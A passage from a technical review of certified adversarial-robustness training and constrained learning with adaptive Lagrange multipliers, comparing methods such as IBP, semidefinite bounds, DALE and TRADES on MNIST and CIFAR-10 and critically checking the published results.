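Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang's bound covers networks with one hidden layer. Moving the input by at most ε per coordinate changes the output by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient anywhere in Δ. That gradient depends on the input only through the slope of each hidden unit, which lies between 0 and 1. Letting the slopes vary freely in that range gives an upper bound that depends on the image only through the network's clean output.

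Maximising over the slopes is still hard, because the problem multiplies unknown slopes by unknown signs. A semidefinite relaxation replaces every unknown number with a vector of length at most 1 and every product with a dot product. Collect the network's weights in a matrix M with D rows, and the dot products in a matrix P, which must be positive semidefinite with diagonal entries of at most 1. Duality then gives

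$$\max_{P}\,\langle M,P\rangle=\min_{c}\; D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_j\max(c_j,0)$$

Here c is a vector of dual variables, not the class vector used earlier, and λ⁺_max is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Any c gives a valid bound, so training minimises jointly over the network weights and c the sum of the classification loss and the weighted dual bound.

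In the two-input example around x = 0, the semidefinite bound is √2, or about 1.41, when the linear term −x₁ is kept exact. This is below 1.5, so the semidefinite relaxation certifies the network, which the triangle relaxation could not do.

Ten classes give 45 pairs, each with one vector c that is shared by all images. Each training step updates nine of these vectors and requires nine top eigenvectors. Training therefore also produces the certificate, which on MNIST was almost as good as the one obtained by solving the semidefinite programmes exactly. Solving them took around eight hours for one network. Adjusting the weight on each pair of classes every 20 epochs, according to how often that pair produced the largest bound, improved both the certificate and the error under PGD compared with equal weights.

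On MNIST at radius 0.1, the network had a clean error of 4.2% and a certified error of 35%. Wong and Kolter supplied a network with the same architecture, trained on their linear bound, so the two can be compared directly.

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is nearly useless for the network trained on the other, although both networks resist PGD fairly well. Training on a bound therefore makes a network more robust and also steers its weights towards values for which that bound is tight. The later paper *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) extends the semidefinite approach to arbitrary ReLU networks and gives meaningful guarantees for three networks that were not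 trained on its bound.

### A second network that predicts the multipliers

Dvijotham and colleagues train a second network, the verifier, to predict the multipliers λ instead of solving for them. For each image, the verifier takes the classifier's activations and the correct label and outputs λ. Both networks then take a gradient step on the same weighted sum of the clean loss and a penalty on the dual bound. The verifier's step tightens the bound, while the classifier's step improves its accuracy and makes it easier to verify.

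This works only because every λ gives a valid bound. A neural network's predictions are approximate, so it could not reliably produce multipliers that had to satisfy constraints or be exactly optimal. What the network learns from one image also helps with the next. On MNIST, training matched Wong and Kolter's result in six minutes, which was roughly 25 times faster than their training after correcting for hardware.

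The table gives percentage errors from this early work. Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.03 is close to 8/255.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Raghunathan and colleagues | 4.2 | 15 | 35 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 1.80 | 4.11 | 5.82 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Dvijotham and colleagues | 1.20 | 2.87 | 4.44 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Wong and Kolter | 20.38 | 33.74 | 40.67 |
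| SVHN, 0.01 | Dvijotham and colleagues | 16.59 | 33.14 | 37.56 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Dvijotham and colleagues | 51.36 | 67.28 | 73.33 |

The CIFAR-10 result was the first non-trivial guarantee for that dataset, but the network misclassified half of the clean images. A network of similar size trained with PGD had 39.00% clean error and almost the same error under PGD, but no certificate.

In an ablation, Dvijotham and colleagues fixed every multiplier at zero, which amounts to IBP, and put all the weight on the bound. Certified error rose from 4.44% to 5.00% on MNIST, from 41.52% to 45.92% on SVHN and from 70.79% to 72.21% on CIFAR-10. The learned multipliers helped on all three datasets, but zero multipliers already achieved most of the result, which raises doubts about how much the learned ones contribute.

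### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

Later work found that IBP often trains better networks than tighter bounds do. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations at a radius of 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

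| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (exact linear layers, intervals for uncertain ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals inside, CROWN for the output) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN (triangle with an adaptive lower edge) | 3.36 | 70.2% |

For IBP and hBox, this must result from imperfect optimisation. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, and Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best network a strictly tighter relaxation can certify is at least as good as the best one the looser relaxation can certify.

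They blame two properties of the tighter bounds. The first is that some of these bounds jump when the weights change slightly. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network that computes relu(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. When w is just below zero, CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1, which is correct. When w is just above zero, CROWN switches to the other lower edge of the triangle and the bound drops to nearly 0, although the true minimum is still 1. The gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. The second property is sensitivity, which means that the bound depends on the weights in a strongly non-linear way. This can create poor local minima. Wong and Kolter's relaxation has no such jumps, so sensitivity is the more likely explanation for its low score.

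Balauca and colleagues tested this explanation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens shallow minima. With ordinary gradients, IBP reached 91.23% certified accuracy and DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, reached 90.04%. With smoothed gradients, IBP fell to 90.46% and DeepPoly rose to 91.88%. This reversal is good evidence that the loss surface caused the paradox, although the best smoothed result beats ordinary IBP by only 0.65 points.

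IBP also over-regularises networks. Its intervals don't account for cancellation between units, so it gives 5 instead of 1 in the two-input example. To get a low interval bound, a network has to avoid such cancellations and keep its intervals narrow, which limits the functions it can learn. Tighter bounds can restrict a network too. After Wong and Kolter's training, many convolutional filters were sparse or entirely zero, and about 90% of the units in the third layer were always off.

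### Certified training in 2026

Current methods reduce this over-regularisation by giving up the guarantee during training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{(loss under PGD)}+\alpha\,\text{(IBP bound on the loss)}$$

This value lies between a lower and an upper bound on the robust loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A branch-and-bound verifier provides that proof after training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that leading verifiers use Lagrangian relaxations to handle additional constraints within their bounds. Optimised multipliers are thus now used largely in verification rather than in training.

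The newest methods also use a teacher network trained with PGD. De Palma's CC-Dist moves the new network's internal features closer to the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which replaces the PGD loss with the KL divergence between the teacher's output on the clean image and the new network's output on the perturbed one. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, is designed to limit how much any output can change when the input changes.

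| Dataset and radius | IBP | MTL-IBP | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.18 / 98.37 | 99.25 / 98.53 | 99.01 / 98.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 98.46 / 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 67.72 / 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
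| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

Progress has been large at small radii but slight at 8/255, where AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.56 points higher than IBP's. That lead is barely larger than the ±0.50 confidence interval that De Palma reports for CC-Dist's average over six runs. On ImageNet scaled down to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist certifies 14.12% of images at 1/255, with 28.62% clean accuracy.

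At 8/255, looseness in the final certificate is no longer the main problem. AD-CERT has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier certifies 35.84%, so less than 1% of images are undecided. However, AD-CERT has lower clean accuracy than its PGD-trained teacher, which has the same architecture and reaches 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack. The verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

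Some of the reported progress also reflects better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods and compared the best trade-offs each could reach between clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the older CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over its best published results. At 8/255, plain IBP was still among the best methods when clean accuracy mattered more. They also criticise the common practice of tuning on the test set. Tuning on separate validation images gave strictly worse trade-offs on CIFAR-10, so published figures are probably too high.

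Verification is also slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, checking the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing the set of best trade-offs.

Networks like SortNet avoid this overhead. None of their outputs can change by more than the largest change to an input coordinate, so a prediction is certified at radius ε if the predicted class's output exceeds every other by more than 2ε. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks, emphasises that certification takes a single forward pass and no external verifier. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255, where SortNet leads by more than four points, but ReLU networks are clearly ahead at smaller radii.

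Mixed losses still require the user to choose α before training. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues found that as they lowered α from 0.05, clean accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials per benchmark to map trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, and found that the best settings depended on interactions between α, the training radius and the length of the warm-up.

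## Enforcing a performance requirement with an adaptive multiplier

A constraint on performance removes the need to fix the weight in a mixed loss before training, because a multiplier adjusts that weight during training.

### Two mirror-image problems

Write C(θ) for the average clean loss and R(θ) for the average robust loss. Robey and colleagues look for the most robust network among those with a low enough clean loss:

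$$\min_\theta R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta)\le\rho$$

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, had already posed the mirror image, where ρ limits the robust loss:

$$\min_\theta C(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\theta)\le\rho$$

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, applied this second form to CIFAR-10.

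Apart from constants, the two Lagrangians are R + νC and C + νR, so both problems trade off the same two losses. In the earlier one-weight example, R = θ² and C = (θ − 2)². Minimizing R subject to C ≤ 0.25 gives θ = 1.5, with R = 2.25 and a multiplier of 3. Minimizing C subject to R ≤ 2.25 gives the same θ, with a multiplier of 1/3.

The choice matters in practice because training can measure the clean loss exactly but can only estimate the robust loss with an attack. In the first problem, a weak attack underestimates the objective, but the constraint is still measured correctly. In the second, a weak attack can make the constraint appear satisfied when it isn't. Chamon and colleagues trained against a PGD attack with five steps and no restarts and tested against one with 50 steps and ten restarts, so the limit they enforced applied only to the weaker attack.

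### DALE's outer loop

DALE solves the first problem as follows.

1. Set ν to 0.
2. Draw a batch of m images and take L perturbation steps on each, using the slightly noisy version of PGD described earlier.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and take one descent step on the weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta_p}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\nabla_\theta\big[\ell_{\text{robust}}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)+\nu\,\ell_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\big]$$

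4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every batch in the dataset.
5. Measure the average clean loss over all N training examples and update the multiplier:

$$\nu\leftarrow\big[\nu+\eta_d\,(C(\theta)-\rho)\big]_+$$

6. Return to step 2 with the new ν.

The constraint level ρ appears only in step 5. Between two updates of ν, training is identical to training with a fixed penalty.

The perturbation search, the robust term and the clean term can each use a different loss. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues use the same KL divergence for the search and the robust term, and cross-entropy for the clean term. The KL divergence ignores the labels, so the clean term is the only part of the objective that uses them. A network that gave the same output for every image would minimise the KL divergence, but with ten equally common classes its clean loss would be at least ln 10, or about 2.3, so any ρ below that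 rules it out.

### The multiplier over five epochs

Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the dual step size is 0.5, with one dual update after each epoch.

| Epoch | Clean loss | Clean loss minus ρ | Change in ν | New ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 | +0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.40 | +0.200 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.050 | 0.650 |
| 4 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.050 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.025 | 0.575 |

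The multiplier ν peaks after epoch 3, when the violation is almost gone, because ν adds up all the past violations. After epoch 4 the network satisfies the constraint, but ν falls only slightly. If the clean loss stayed at 0.75, ν would take another 23 epochs to reach zero. This accumulation lets ν settle at a positive value that holds the clean loss at ρ, but it also delays changes in ν, which can cause oscillation.

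Robey and colleagues plot the same pattern for a real run on CIFAR-10. The multiplier rises while the clean loss is above ρ and starts to fall several epochs later, once the network satisfies the constraint.

At ν = 0.65, the clean loss has 39% of the total weight. The total weight is 1 + ν, so a large multiplier also makes the gradient larger, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size, largely removes this side effect.

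### The multiplier as a price

The optimal ν is the rate at which the best robust loss rises as the limit on clean loss tightens, and it is larger when the limit is stricter. In the one-weight example, the optimal ν is 1 at ρ = 1 and 3 at ρ = 0.25, where lowering the limit by another 0.01 raises the best robust loss by about 0.03.

There is a simple upper bound on this price. Suppose some network θ′ has zero clean loss. At θ′ the Lagrangian equals R(θ′) − νρ, and the dual function at ν cannot exceed this value. At the best ν, the dual function is also at least as high as at ν = 0, where it cannot be negative because losses are not. It follows that

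$$\nu^\star\le\frac{R(\theta')}{\rho}$$

Robey and colleagues use a version of this bound. Halving ρ doubles the bound, so a strict limit may need a large multiplier. If no network can meet the requirement, the multiplier keeps growing, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating this growth as a warning sign.

During training, however, ν mostly reflects how large past violations were and how long they lasted, and does not yet measure how sensitive the optimal objective is to the limit. Chamon and colleagues give an example with a limit of 0.1 on the robust loss at a radius of 0.01 (about 2.6/255). The multiplier rose above 200 in the first phase of training but ended between 0 and 0.5, so by then the adversary had little influence on the objective.

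They then took a constrained network and trained it further on the clean loss alone. It became less robust, but stayed more robust than a network trained on the clean loss from a random start. They conclude that the constraint had guided the weights early on to a region with more robust solutions. A fixed loss weight could not be large early in training and small later, although a hand-written schedule could do this.

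### Fixed weights in TRADES and similar methods

TRADES minimises the clean cross-entropy plus β times the KL divergence. DALE's objective on CIFAR-10 is the KL divergence plus ν times the clean cross-entropy, where ν is the multiplier. If ν is held fixed, DALE's loss is ν times the TRADES loss with β = 1/ν.

In their comparisons, Robey and colleagues set β to 6, the value recommended for TRADES, which corresponds to ν = 0.17. They use a weight of 5 for MART and 1 for ALP and CLP, two methods that penalise differences between the network's raw outputs. These weights multiply different penalties, so one method's weight is little help in choosing another's.

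### The case for constraints over penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed weights are often the wrong default when a requirement must be met. One reason is that a non-convex problem may have no weight that gives the right solution. In their cosine example, every fixed weight gives a solution that either violates the constraint or satisfies it by more than necessary. An adaptive multiplier finds the right solution, but only with damping.

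They also report that removing half of a network's weights took seven training runs when they searched for a suitable coefficient by repeated bisection, whereas a constrained method can do it in one.

In another task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. The experiment used the same 20 numbers, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as penalty coefficients and then as dual step sizes. None of the coefficients met the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The closest coefficient gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the constrained method. The paper concedes that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a coefficient that works. The experiment therefore shows that the step size needs less precise tuning than the coefficient, not that a penalty must fail on this task. Updating the multiplier added 5.2% to the running time in this task and 1.6%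 in the sparsity task.

Finally, they argue that stating the requirement as a level ρ improves accountability. Raising ρ openly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes it but looks like ordinary tuning. Anyone can also check the trained network against the stated level.

However, someone must choose ρ too. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a quantity with no clear threshold, and clean cross-entropy usually has none. Robey and colleagues tried eleven values of ρ between 0.1 and 1.1. Chamon and colleagues chose their limits by trial and error to reach particular levels of adversarial accuracy, which is the kind of search that constraints are supposed to avoid.

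Still, ρ seems to transfer between networks better than a penalty weight would. At each of the eleven levels, Robey and colleagues' ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had clean accuracies within two points of each other, though their robust accuracies differed by up to 15 points. A constraint is clearly preferable when the limit is set externally, for example by the loss of a classifier already in use. For a user who just wants a good trade-off, trying several values of ρ takes as many runs as trying several values of β.

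### A limit on loss is not a limit on accuracy

An average cross-entropy of 0.8 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities for the correct class is e^−0.8, or 0.45. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 on every image has an accuracy of 100% if it spreads the remaining 0.55 evenly over nine wrong classes, but zero if it puts all of it on one wrong class.

A limit ρ on the average loss guarantees high accuracy only if ρ is low. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so a network with an average loss of 0.1 misclassifies at most 14% of images. If ρ is above 0.69, it guarantees nothing about accuracy. The networks that Robey and colleagues trained at ρ = 0.8 still classified about 84% of clean images correctly, but the user could only learn this by training one.

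Constraining the error rate directly would avoid the problem. The dual update could use the error rate itself, but the weight step needs a useful gradient, which the error rate doesn't provide. For such constraints, Chamon and colleagues therefore replace the error count with a smooth sigmoid function. The limit then applies to an approximation of the error rate, which is still closer to what the user wants than cross-entropy is.

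### Step sizes, update frequency and schedules

Robey and colleagues tried dual step sizes from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and they recommend making the dual step significantly smaller than the primal one. On CIFAR-10 they settled on a dual step of 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.01 for the weights. Chamon and colleagues also list dual steps a tenth the size of the primal ones.

This ratio isn't a general rule, because weights and multipliers have different scales. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001 for its multipliers and 0.00001 for the weights of one of its language models.

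The number of updates to ν matters as much as the step size. DALE's listing updates ν once per epoch, but its experiments probably updated it after every batch. At ρ = 0.8, the violation starts at about 1.5, so one update per epoch with the published step size of 0.001 would raise ν by at most about 0.0015 each time. Reaching 0.17, the equivalent of TRADES's usual weight, would take at least 110 epochs, yet the plotted run satisfied its constraint after several. The reported running times imply about 385 batches per epoch, and 385 steps of 0.001 have roughly the effect of one step of 0.4, close to the 0.5 in the worked example.

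The numbers from Chamon and colleagues have a similar problem. They report updating the multiplier with Adam once per epoch, with a step size of at most 0.001. Adam changes a variable by roughly its step size at each update, so the multiplier could not have reached 200 in any realistic number of epochs. Anyone copying either set of numbers should check that the multiplier moves.

Updating the multiplier ν once per epoch uses an accurate average of the constraint loss, but the weights train for a whole epoch on an outdated ν. Recomputing the clean loss also requires an extra forward pass through the dataset, though this takes little compute compared with ten attack steps per image. Updating ν after every batch uses a loss that training has already computed and reacts sooner, but that loss is noisy, so ν fluctuates.

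The starting value of ν also varies between papers. Robey and colleagues start at 0, Chamon and Ribeiro at 1, and Lin and colleagues at random values. Ramirez and colleagues favour 0 because choosing any other value means assuming a trade-off in advance, although later updates can correct it. With DALE's KL loss, however, starting at 0 means the network trains without labels until the first dual update. This is harmless if that update comes after one batch, but it would waste the first epoch if ν changed only once per epoch.

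The multiplier also needs time to converge. Robey and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and delayed the first learning rate cut until epoch 150 so that ν could converge first. The methods with fixed weights performed almost equally well on a more standard schedule of 120 epochs, with the first cut after epoch 55. Chamon and colleagues report that constrained training can take two to five times as many epochs as adversarial training, depending on how hard the constraint is to satisfy. This offsets some of the savings from not tuning a penalty. At five times as many epochs, constrained training would take about as long as five ordinary runs with different weights.

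### Separate limits for classes and individuals

An average can hide large differences between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training can cause serious disparities between classes in both clean accuracy and robustness, and proposed a framework called Fair Robust Learning to reduce them. In a constrained formulation, each class k can have its own limit on robust loss and its own multiplier:

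$$R_k(\theta)\le\rho_k,\qquad \nu_k\leftarrow\big[\nu_k+\eta_d\,(R_k(\theta)-\rho_k)\big]_+$$

Suppose the robust loss is 1.5 on cats and 0.6 on cars, with equal numbers of each. The average is 1.05, so the model satisfies a single limit of 1.1 on the average loss. If each class instead has its own limit of 1.1 and the dual step size is 0.5, the multiplier for cats rises by 0.2 while the multiplier for cars stays at zero, so training then puts more weight on cats.

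Per-class constraints make batch updates noisier because a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains only about 13 from each class. If the limit is too strict for one hard class, that class's multiplier can grow until the class dominates training. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory, despite Fair Robust Learning and several other methods.

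Chamon and Ribeiro go further and give every training example its own constraint. Their network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and its prediction must stay nearly the same when the person's recorded gender changes. Changing the recorded gender altered an unconstrained network's prediction for about 8% of people in the test set. With the constraints, predictions were insensitive to gender for more than 99%.

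The individual multipliers also show where the requirement is hardest to meet. Chamon and Ribeiro found that the fifth of people with the largest multipliers included a higher share who were non-white, born outside the US or married, and infer that the network had to overcome other biases correlated with gender.

They also draw the radius ε in a robustness constraint from a distribution instead of fixing it, so the constraint limits the average loss over attacks of different sizes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy then fell more gradually as the attack grew, but accuracy on clean images was slightly lower.

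### Consistency under paraphrase

Lin and colleagues apply constraints to language models that detect hallucinations. Each model predicts whether a document supports a claim. They paraphrase the text by translating it into French and back, which should not change the answer. One constraint limits the divergence between the predictions on the original and the paraphrase, and another limits the cross-entropy on the paraphrase. The paraphrase serves as a perturbation, but the method does not search for the worst-case paraphrase.

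Both limits are zero, and the divergence and the cross-entropy are never negative, so the constraints never have slack and the multipliers can never fall. In effect, the method applies penalties that grow throughout training, with no level at which they could settle.

The adaptive version averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79.73% over eleven datasets, compared with 77.29% for fixed multipliers. Lin and colleagues do not say how they chose the fixed values, so poor choices could explain part of the difference. Positive limits would test the method better, because the multipliers could then both rise and fall.

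### Safety cost under attack

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected total safety cost below a limit, often using a multiplier. But an agent that meets the limit under normal conditions may exceed it when an attacker alters its observations.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore places the limit on an estimate of the worst-case cost. For each state, the method uses convex relaxation to find the actions the agent might choose for any observation within the attack radius. It then estimates the future cost as if the agent took the worst of these actions at every step.

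Suppose the current step costs 1 and future costs are discounted by a factor of 0.9. The agent's intended next action has a future cost of 2, but an altered observation could make it choose one with a future cost of 10. The ordinary estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the worst-case estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A limit of 5 holds for the first and fails for the second, so a multiplier tied to the worst-case estimate would rise where an ordinary one would not. (The training target printed in the paper takes the minimum over these actions instead of the maximum. This would estimate the attacker's least harmful choice and is presumably a misprint.)

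Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduced the safety cost by a factor of up to 190.77 under attacks whose perturbations build up over time. TCRL also adds two constraints on the reward sequence, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the worst-case limit.

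## What adaptive multipliers gain over a fixed attack

An adaptive multiplier could improve on a fixed training recipe by giving the user better control of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, raising accuracy for the same amount of computation, or making the network robust to attacks it was not trained on. The experiments give good evidence for better control and mixed evidence for higher accuracy, but they hardly test attacks not used in training.

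### DALE and its competitors on CIFAR-10

In 2021, Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with DALE and with several methods that use fixed loss weights, all at a perturbation radius of 8/255. "Robust" means the percentage accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean | Robust | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 0.01 | 28 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 48.1 | 288 |
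| CLP | 79.8 | 48.4 | 341 |
| ALP | 75.9 | 48.8 | 341 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 | 422 |
| MART | 78.9 | 49.8 | 314 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 | 421 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 | 423 |
| DALE, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 | 421 |

At ρ = 0.8, DALE beats PGD training by 1.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.0 points of robust accuracy. Its lead over TRADES is 4.3 points on clean images but only 0.5 under attack. On MNIST the differences are smaller. DALE reaches 99.1% clean accuracy and 94.5% under ten-step PGD, compared with 98.9% and 94.0% for TRADES.

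The paper's tables are inconsistent in two places. One table gives ρ = 1.0 for the network with 82.1% clean accuracy, while two others give ρ = 1.1. Clean accuracy at ρ = 0.8 is 85.0% in two tables and 83.8% in another, although the accuracies under attack are identical. If 83.8% is correct, DALE only matches PGD training on clean images at ρ = 0.8. The paper's main claim, that DALE exceeds 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy at the same time, holds either way, because a network at ρ = 0.7 reached 85.3% and 50.3%.

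None of these figures includes a spread over repeated runs. When Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 three times with each of several methods in 2026, their CIFAR-10 results varied by roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. DALE's half-point lead over TRADES in robust accuracy could therefore be mostly noise, but its lead in clean accuracy is too large for that. The comparison also favours DALE because it shows DALE at several constraint levels and each competitor at a single weight. TRADES can also trade clean accuracy for robustness if the user changes β.

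The 2021 paper claims that DALE outperforms the best existing methods. Robey's 2024 thesis reports the same CIFAR-10 results but claims only that DALE performs similarly to those methods and sometimes better, which is a fairer summary.

### Does adapting the multiplier cause the gain?

To test this, Robey and colleagues removed the dual update and trained with ν fixed at ten values between 0.1 and 1.0. The table gives six of them.

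| Fixed ν | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| 0.2 | 86.8 | 49.3 |
| 0.3 | 86.3 | 48.2 |
| 0.5 | 86.5 | 46.8 |
| 0.7 | 85.8 | 46.0 |
| 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

No fixed weight reached 50% robust accuracy, so they conclude that DALE's robustness relies on adapting ν. I don't think the results support this. The network with ν fixed at 0.1 beats DALE at ρ = 0.5 on both clean and robust accuracy. DALE is more robust only at ρ = 0.7 and above, where it gives up some clean accuracy, and the ablation includes no fixed weight with a similar tradeoff. Robust accuracy rises as ν falls, and 0.1 was the smallest value they tried, so a weight of 0.05 might well have passed 50%.

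Once ν settles, DALE trains with a fixed weight, so any gain must come from finding that weight without a search or from reaching a network that a constant weight throughout training would not have reached.

The ablation also casts doubt on the comparison with TRADES. The TRADES baseline corresponds to a fixed ν of about 0.17, which lies between the first two rows of the table. Its robust accuracy of 49.6% is close to the 49.3% to 49.5% in the ablation, but its clean accuracy of 80.7% is about six points lower than that of the fixed-weight networks. The objectives are almost the same and neither method adapts its weight, so something else in the set-up must explain the difference in clean accuracy.

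One possible cause of the difference is the overall size of the loss. At this weight, DALE's loss is a sixth of the TRADES loss, so its gradients are a sixth as large. Both methods used the same weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the network's parameters, so the penalty was six times as strong relative to the loss gradients in DALE. The unexplained difference is larger than DALE's entire lead over TRADES in clean accuracy.

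A better test would be to take the final ν from a DALE run and train new networks with ν fixed at that value from the start, repeating both kinds of run several times. If the results matched, adapting ν would save a search for the weight but would not improve accuracy.

### Control of the trade-off

The evidence for control is better. Robey and colleagues varied ρ for two architectures:

| ρ | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, robust |
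|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.0 | 1.5 | 93.8 | 16.7 |
| 0.2 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 93.7 | 16.3 |
| 0.3 | 88.7 | 31.2 | 90.1 | 24.8 |
| 0.4 | 86.4 | 44.3 | 86.2 | 38.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 | 86.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.6 | 85.6 | 49.0 | 86.1 | 52.0 |
| 0.7 | 85.3 | 50.3 | 84.7 | 51.4 |
| 0.8 | 83.8 | 50.1 | 84.3 | 50.8 |
| 0.9 | 83.8 | 51.3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| 1.0 | 82.2 | 51.2 | 82.1 | 50.1 |
| 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 | 80.4 | 49.9 |

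With ResNet-18, raising ρ almost always lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. The fixed weight ν did not control this trade-off in these experiments. Increasing ν from 0.1 to 1.0 puts ten times as much weight on the clean loss, which should favour clean accuracy, yet clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points and robust accuracy by 3.7.

Limiting the clean loss does not guarantee a good trade-off, though. At ρ = 0.1, the ResNet-18 had 93.0% clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Single-step PGD training kept almost the same clean accuracy with 23.7% robust accuracy, and the two-step version beat DALE at ρ = 0.3 on both measures. For keeping clean accuracy above 90%, weakening the attack works much better than setting a strict limit on clean loss. A strict limit makes ν large, so the robust loss has little influence on training.

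ResNet-50 did best at ρ = 0.6. Relaxing the limit further, to 1.1, lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points and robust accuracy by 2.1, so accepting a higher clean loss does not always improve robustness. A looser limit can't worsen the best achievable robust loss, so either training failed to find the best network or test accuracy did not follow the training loss.

Each level of ρ also needs its own training run, but the trade-off can instead be adjusted after training. *VanillaBench* compared the clean accuracy of 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with that of the best ordinary classifier. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust and a non-robust classifier, lost the least accuracy, 4.27 points, compared with an average loss of 12.01 points. It needs no further training, but it has to run both classifiers on every image.

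### Accuracy at equal cost

Updating the multiplier takes almost no time. DALE needed 1.098 seconds per batch, compared with 1.081 for TRADES. Both were slower than PGD training, which took 0.735 seconds.

DALE's longer training schedule has a larger effect on training time. At the reported speeds, its 200 epochs take about 23.5 hours, while the 120 epochs that suffice for the fixed-weight methods take about 14 hours with TRADES and 9.6 with PGD training. A single DALE run takes two-thirds longer than a TRADES run, but DALE takes less time in total if the user would otherwise train TRADES with two or more values of β and the first choice of ρ is acceptable.

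DALE compares better with fewer attack steps. With three steps, it was 2.1 points more robust than ten-step PGD training and slightly more accurate on clean images. If attack time is proportional to the number of steps, an epoch of three-step DALE takes about 170 seconds, so 200 epochs would take roughly as long as 120 epochs of ten-step PGD. But the gain may come from DALE's KL loss, so a three-step TRADES run would be the proper comparison.

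### Limiting the robust loss instead

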